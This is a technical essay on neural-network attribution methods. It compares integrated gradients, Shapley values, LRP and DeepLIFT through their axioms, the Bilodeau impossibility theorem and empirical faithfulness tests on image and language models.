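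The second claim fails because symmetry preservation applies only when the two features start at the same value and end at the same value. Lerma and Lucas proved in 2021 that, in that case, a path must keep the two features equal throughout if no feature reverses direction. But if the features start or end at different values, the path can bend.

For example, let each feature complete a fraction α^(1 + d) of its change by stage α, where d is the size of that change. Features with equal changes move together, so the method preserves symmetry. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the path is (α², 3α⁴), and for x₁x₂ the attributions are:

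- x₁: ∫₀¹ 3α⁴ × 2α dα = 1
- x₂: ∫₀¹ α² × 12α³ dα = 2

The straight line gives 1.5 to each. Lerma and Lucas use a different bend and say that it keeps the path monotone, but between the same two points their formula first takes x₁ down to about −0.56. The bend above is monotone, so their conclusion still holds. They call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines without some justification.

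Other researchers have used curved paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise in the heatmap, and proves that the method preserves symmetry. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proves the same for its own curved paths, but repeats the 2017 claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry for every function.

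Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since found several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients. Among methods that use one monotone path, symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance are enough to single it out. Affine scale invariance requires that converting units not change the attributions, so the path must keep the same shape for every input and baseline. This excludes the bend above, which depends on the size of each change and therefore on the units.

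Their other results compare integrated gradients with all attribution methods, and need stronger axioms. One of these, proportionality, requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. For min(1, i₁ + i₂) at (1, 3), the attributions must be (¼, ¾), which integrated gradients give. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare the features to investors whose return depends only on the total invested, but admit that the axiom seems more sensible for investors than for machine learning. They also doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and see the extra axioms as describing when integrated gradients are preferable.

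### Two answers for min(x₁, x₂)

The main alternative to integrated gradients is Shapley values, which average each feature's effect on the output over every order of switching the features from baseline to input. They satisfy the three axioms, as well as Sensitivity(b), linearity and symmetry preservation. Each order is a monotone path that changes one feature at a time. The claim that only one path method preserves symmetry therefore excludes Shapley values only because they average several paths.

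Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function min(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line from baseline to input, the points (α, 3α), x₁ is always the smaller feature. The output therefore equals x₁ along the whole line, the derivatives are (1, 0), and the integrated gradients attributions are (1, 0).

We can also switch the features one at a time. If x₁ goes first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so x₂ gets the credit, and vice versa. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of (½, ½).

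Suppose a workshop has one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels, so it can build one bicycle. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the frame, since the workshop would still have enough wheels if it lost a pair. Shapley values credit the frame and the wheels equally, since a bicycle needs both. DeepLIFT's developers considered answers like the first misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other, which seems right, since none of their axioms rules out either.

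Their remaining objections to Shapley values are practical. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000! ways, far too many to try. Even a single order requires 10,000 runs of the network, whereas integrated gradients need 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The partly switched inputs also mix pixels from the photograph with pixels from the baseline, and may be unlike anything in the network's training data. These are good reasons to use integrated gradients on images, but they don't apply to the bicycle, where there are only two orders.

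The same disagreement appears with powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give x₁ a hundred times as much as x₂, in proportion to the exponents, while Shapley values give them equal amounts. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who present this example, find the equal split naive given the function's structure. But setting either feature to zero still removes the whole output, so someone who cares about the effect of removing a feature could defend the equal split here too.

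### What a user can infer

If a method satisfies Sensitivity(b), a non-zero attribution proves that the model's output depends on the feature for at least some inputs. With integrated gradients, it also proves that the derivative with respect to that feature is non-zero somewhere on the line from the baseline to the input. An attribution of zero doesn't prove that the output is independent of the feature, because the feature may equal its baseline value, or its positive and negative effects along the line may cancel.

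Users often want to know more than this, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. The impossibility theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2024 shows that many attribution methods can't reliably answer such questions. It applies under three conditions:

1. The method is complete.
2. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that the method would give it for its own function alone.
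3. The model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Bilodeau and colleagues call the second condition linearity, but it differs from the 2017 axiom of that name. The method that ignores the model satisfies the 2017 axiom but fails this condition. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₂, the function belonging to x₁ is 0, yet the method gives x₁ an attribution of 0.9. The 2017 axiom and Sensitivity(b) together imply the condition, so the theorem covers integrated gradients and Shapley values.

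Two models show how it works. Each has one feature, with baseline 0 and input 2:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 2x − ¾x² | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Any rule that uses only the attribution must treat the two models alike. If it outputs "rising" with probability p, it is right about x/2 with probability p and right about the other model with probability 1 − p. Its average accuracy over the two models is therefore 1/2, the same as a coin toss. The second condition extends the argument to models with many features, since we can replace one feature's function with another without changing the other features' attributions.

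The theorem states this for a general test that tries to distinguish two kinds of behaviour near the input. The test's lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first kind of behaviour, plus its lowest probability over all models with the second, is at most 1. Bilodeau and colleagues derive similar limits for recourse, where someone like a loan applicant wants to know which change would improve the prediction, and for finding spurious features, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. They also prove that plain gradients, which aren't complete, can succeed if the neighbourhood is small enough.

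Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what users can learn from them. Sarpong and Commey summarise it differently, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. A method that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions isn't necessarily informative either. *Matryoshka attribution* shows that its own scores, which rank the parts of a language model, are neither complete nor linear in this sense. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing in the method, so the sum of the scores carries no information. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the method, but that is no evidence that the method can answer questions about local behaviour.

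For someone who still wants to use attributions, the theorem's weak point is its third condition. In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's change from the baseline gives the coefficient, which fully describes the feature's effect. A limit on curvature can also be enough. For example, an attribution of 1 over a change of 2 in a one-feature model means that the average slope is ½. If we know that the slope changes by at most M per unit of x, the slope at x = 2 is within M of this average. When M is 0.1, the slope there is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the output is rising. In the table's second model, the slope changes by 1.5 per unit, which is just enough to allow a slope of −1.

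*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea by calling an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set. Complexity here measures how well the models in a set can fit random noise. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the model is known to have small slopes and little curvature. Shapley-value explanations are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

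This is consistent with the success of plain gradients in the work of Bilodeau and colleagues, because the two results concern different distances from the input. A gradient describes a differentiable model accurately very close to the input, and how close depends on the model. Without a limit on curvature, the gradient does not constrain the output at any fixed distance. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose how smooth or simple a model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. A bank could do this for a small credit model, but useful limits on curvature are much harder to obtain for a large image network. Repeatedly running the model on altered inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, needs no such limit.

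## What tests on trained networks show

Most of the examples that distinguish between attribution methods have only two or three features. They show that a method can fail, but not how badly it fails in a trained network. Researchers have since measured how much attributions differ between equivalent trained networks, and whether methods that satisfy the axioms also do well on other tests.

### Two ways to multiply the same matrices

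You et al. had shown that AttnLRP divides the credit for x₁x₂x₃ differently when the order of multiplication changes. To see how much this matters, they trained linear-attention networks to recognise handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. One network multiplied the queries by the keys first, and the other multiplied the keys by the values first. The networks had the same weights, so they computed the same function, with an accuracy of 85%.

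For each image, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two networks' attribution maps, and between each map and leave-one-out. The averages were:

| Method | Between the two networks | With leave-one-out, first network | With leave-one-out, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

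Integrated gradients and leave-one-out are both implementation invariant, so they had to score 1.00 between the networks, and those scores mainly confirm that the code worked. AttnLRP's correlation of 0.79 is more informative. It means that a straight-line fit to one network's map explains about 62% of the variation in the other's. The rest of the variation comes from an implementation choice that a programmer would normally make for speed.

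These small networks had no softmax. In standard attention, the softmax prevents such regrouping, so we can't infer from the 0.79 how much AttnLRP's maps would vary between equivalent versions of a language model.

### An inserted layer

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) set up a more extreme case in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, gave each one its own classification head (the final layers that produce the scores), and cut all connections between that head and the other three photographs. Pixels in those three can't affect that head's score, so any credit they receive for it is a mistake.

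Integrated gradients and gradient times input passed this test almost perfectly, because the derivative for a disconnected pixel is zero. LRP also passed. The researchers mostly used its z⁺ rule, which distributes relevance only to units that contribute positively.

They then inserted an extra layer in front of the head. Most of its units preserve the original signal. Two other units each add up the activity from the disconnected photographs, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, and feed their totals to the head. The totals cancel, so the network's output is unchanged for every input.

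Suppose the connected photograph contributes 4 to a unit in the head, and the additional units contribute 96 and −96, so the sum is still 4. The z⁺ rule ignores the −96 and divides the relevance in proportion to 4 and 96, so 96% of it goes to photographs that have no effect on the score. In Rao and colleagues' heatmaps for VGG19, an image classifier, nearly all the attribution moves to the disconnected photographs.

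Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a layer, so the experiment shows how wrong LRP can be but doesn't measure how wrong it usually is. Someone could add the layer on purpose, though, and no test of the outputs would detect it. Integrated gradients would be unaffected. The altered loan model described earlier can mislead them only because it gives different outputs for unrealistic inputs.

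### Canonization

The usual fix is canonization, which means rewriting a network in a standard form before computing attributions. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) defines it as replacing a model with one that has the same outputs but lacks the problematic components. In practice, this mostly means merging batch-normalisation layers into neighbouring layers, so that LRP produces the same map for networks that compute the same function.

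Merging is simple when normalisation directly follows a convolution, as in many common image networks. It is harder in DenseNets, where each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, so a single output may feed several normalisation layers with different constants. A consistent map may still be poor. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* reports that LRP seemed incompatible with fully connected layers combined with batch normalisation.

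Canonization could also undo the layer that Rao and colleagues inserted. That layer is linear, so merging it with the next one cancels the plus and minus signs. If we put a ReLU on each additional unit and moved the minus sign to the second unit's outgoing weight, the output would stay the same, because VGG19's features are never negative, but the layers would no longer merge. Canonization removes only the differences that someone has written a rule for, so it would miss this one without a new rule.

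Attention layers are a bigger obstacle. Transformers use layer normalisation, which a program can't fold into fixed weights, and their attention weights also depend on the input, so no single set of merged weights would work for every sentence.

According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), some versions of LRP, such as CP-LRP, hold the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed at their values for the current input. This makes the layer linear for that input, but someone still has to decide which quantities to treat as constants. You et al. suggest canonizing whole attention blocks but leave this to future work.

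### Integrated gradients and leave-one-out

You and colleagues used leave-one-out as their reference for each feature's true importance. By that standard, integrated gradients did badly on the digits, with a correlation of −0.37, even though it satisfies all three axioms.

The negative correlation is surprising because the digit networks consist mostly of triple products. For a sum of products of three different pixels, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give each pixel exactly a third of what leave-one-out gives it, so the two maps would correlate perfectly. The networks' biases may have contributed to the negative correlation, and so may the baseline, which You and colleagues don't report.

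Their scaling may also have contributed. They divided each map by its total so that it added up to 1. If the total is negative, this reverses the sign of every attribution in the map, and therefore the sign of the map's correlation with another map.

They also tested BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They used two datasets, SST, which consists of single sentences, and IMDB, which consists of full reviews. The features were tokens (words or parts of words), and leave-one-out masked them one at a time. In a separate deletion test, they removed tokens in order of attribution, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. The larger the gap between the two results, the better the method separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

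| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Integrated gradients came last on every measure. Even attention rollout did better, although it uses only the attention weights, which it multiplies through the layers. On IMDB, the gap for integrated gradients was negative, so removing the text they ranked lowest did more damage than removing the text they ranked highest.

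CP-LRP agreed best with leave-one-out, and You et al. traced its advantage over AttnLRP to the softmax. Treating the attention weights as constants only in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation with leave-one-out on SST from 0.22 to 0.55, while doing so only in layers 1 to 6 raised it to 0.29. They argue that AttnLRP's softmax rule relies on the local slope, which can miss the large effect of removing a token.

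### Why leave-one-out is a contestable yardstick

Leave-one-out answers a different question from integrated gradients, so even a strongly negative correlation doesn't prove that either is wrong. Consider the function

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.2x₃,

with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1.2. Integrated gradients give (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), which adds up to the full rise. Leave-one-out gives (0, 0, 0.2), because either of the first two features can replace the other. The correlation between these attributions is exactly −1. Leave-one-out correctly reports what happens when we remove one feature, but it leaves five-sixths of the rise unexplained.

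Film reviews can contain the same kind of redundancy. If a reviewer calls a film both "brilliant" and "superb", removing one of those words may hardly change the classifier's score. A method that credits both words will then disagree with leave-one-out, even if the classifier relies on that kind of praise.

Removing a feature also creates an unusual input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that the network's random starting weights can then influence the measured importance, since training never determined how the network should handle such inputs. Changing the value that replaces the feature doesn't necessarily help. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that zeros, averages, random noise and values drawn from other examples can all create inputs that never occurred in training. You et al.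 acknowledge that their masking may have this problem.

Their deletion results give another reason for caution. Both versions of LRP had a larger deletion gap than leave-one-out, more than twice as large on IMDB. If leave-one-out measured each token's true importance, we wouldn't expect methods that correlate with it at about 0.25 to do so much better.

But these objections don't fully explain the poor results of integrated gradients. The deletion test removes many tokens, so if two words can replace each other, it eventually removes both. Ancona and colleagues had recommended integrated gradients for capturing such joint effects. The method's failure on both tests is therefore stronger evidence against it on BERT than the correlation alone, although both tests rely on altered text.

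Other tests have similar problems. *ICE* (2026) compared ways of removing words for seven language models. Deletion made attributions look more faithful than the alternative did on short texts, but for most models the reverse was true on long texts. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on 10 architectures, and none of the earlier methods was reliable on every family of vision transformers. One popular test, Faithfulness Correlation, gave results indistinguishable from noise wherever it was defined. Like Sensitivity-n, it compares the sum of some features' attributions with the effect of removing those features.

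### Grids of photographs

The grid test with disconnected photographs avoids this problem because it removes no pixels. Rao and colleagues put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners and disconnected one of them from the class score. Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method that averages gradients over an image, wrongly highlighted both. Integrated gradients highlighted only the connected one, as Sensitivity(b) requires. Plain gradients also pass, however, and the test doesn't measure whether a method highlights the right pixels within the connected photograph.

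The ranking of methods changed when Rao and colleagues left all four photographs connected. They explained the score for one photograph's class and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on that photograph. LRP with the z⁺ rule did best. Positive attributions from pixel-level integrated gradients were almost as likely to fall on the wrong photograph as on the right one.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the network may use features of one dog when it scores the class of another. LRP's success also depended heavily on its settings, and it did poorly when the rule gave little extra weight to positive contributions. Rao and colleagues suggest that discarding negative contributions produces tidy heatmaps because the attributions keep their sign as they pass back through the layers, but that it also leaves out part of the network's computation.

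Blurring the maps also helped. On VGG19, integrated gradients blurred over a window of 257 pixels located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at its usual layer. But the blur also spread some credit across the boundary into disconnected photographs, which violates Sensitivity(b), an axiom that the original method satisfies.

### How closely DeepLIFT tracks integrated gradients

Ancona and colleagues found close agreement between DeepLIFT's attributions and those of integrated gradients, especially in simple models. They tested digit classifiers with four different activation functions, a small network for colour images, Inception v3, and two networks for film reviews. The agreement suggests that DeepLIFT's dependence on implementation doesn't usually cause large errors in ordinary networks, since we would expect such errors to make the two methods' attributions differ noticeably.

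The exception was one of the film-review networks, an LSTM. Its gates multiply values together, and this version of DeepLIFT handles products in a way that breaks completeness. The disagreement came from this, rather than from rearranged ReLUs like those in the 2017 counterexample.

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can agree and still be wrong. On Inception v3, all the gradient-based methods, including these two, were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

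DeepLIFT also did better in one test with settings that made it less like integrated gradients. In 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues reset hidden units of a digit classifier and measured how well each method predicted the effect. In the second convolutional layer, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients had almost the same error, about 255. The package's default settings, which include RevealCancel, reduced the error to 146 in that layer, but only from 454 to 422 in the first. This was the developers' own test on a single network, but it shows that a method can break implementation invariance and still predict the effects of an intervention better than one that satisfies it.

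### Language models in 2026

Recent comparisons on language models mostly agree with the poor results on BERT. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports low or negative faithfulness scores for integrated gradients. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found integrated gradients less faithful than its own method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both papers were promoting a rival method. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which doesn't introduce a new method, found gradient-based attributions less faithful than LRP in cases where language models failed.

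One cause may be the path, which for text usually scales the word vectors up from zero. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that vectors near zero are unlike anything in the training data, and that the gradients there are large enough to dominate the integral. With Inception, by contrast, the dimmed photographs gave useful gradients that were missing at full brightness because of saturation.

An experiment with a more natural baseline had better results. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained a small module that adjusts a language model's internal activity at each token, so that its predictions resemble those it would give if the user had added a suggestion to the prompt or removed one. They used integrated gradients to divide the credit for this effect among the adjustments. Their baseline was the model's normal state,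 with no adjustments.

They then removed adjustments one at a time, which is leave-one-out applied inside the network. The effects of removal had a median rank correlation with integrated gradients of 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Ranking the adjustments by size alone gave lower correlations, 0.36 and 0.53. Each correlation used ten adjustments, five with the largest attributions and five chosen at random, and this mix makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Still, the result suggests that the poor scores on text come partly from the baseline and the path, which the three axioms do not specify.

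Completeness can also fail in newer architectures such as mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As the word vectors grow from zero, the router may switch from one sub-network to another, which can make the output jump, and integrated gradients miss such jumps. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports large errors in the sum of the attributions for one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B, on 120 questions. Keeping the routing fixed along the path reduced the errors substantially, but the attributions then explain a model with frozen routing, whose output at the baseline may differ from the original model's.

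Nguyen also found that completeness can conflict with the results of tests that alter the input to see which tokens matter. Completeness is still a useful check on the calculation, but attributions can add up to the correct total while crediting the wrong tokens.

### Stability

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues introduce an index of how stable an explanation is when conditions change slightly. They add noise to the input, duplicate a feature, move to another stage of training, or take the next step in a time series. If the average change in the attributions is Δ, the score is 1/(1 + Δ), so an explanation that never changes scores 1.

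A network at two stages of training usually computes two different functions, so comparing its attributions at those stages doesn't test implementation invariance. A change in the attributions also doesn't always mean the method is at fault. When Sengupta and colleagues duplicated a sensor reading, integrated gradients divided the credit almost equally between the copies. The researchers treat this as a failure, but if the model uses both copies, sharing the credit is reasonable and completeness allows it.

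On brain recordings, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT changed by nearly the same amount under noise (Δ = 0.997 and 0.998). Between stages of training, integrated gradients changed less than DeepLIFT (0.68 compared with 0.97). These figures may be unreliable, because the same table lists −0.29 for another method and Δ cannot be negative by definition.

Sengupta and colleagues point out that the index also doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct. An explanation that gives the same attributions for every input gets a perfect score. When the researchers predicted the outcome from each method's top-ranked features, the features from this constant explanation accounted for none of the variation. Those from gradient times input accounted for 87%, although that method's stability score over time was only 0.21.
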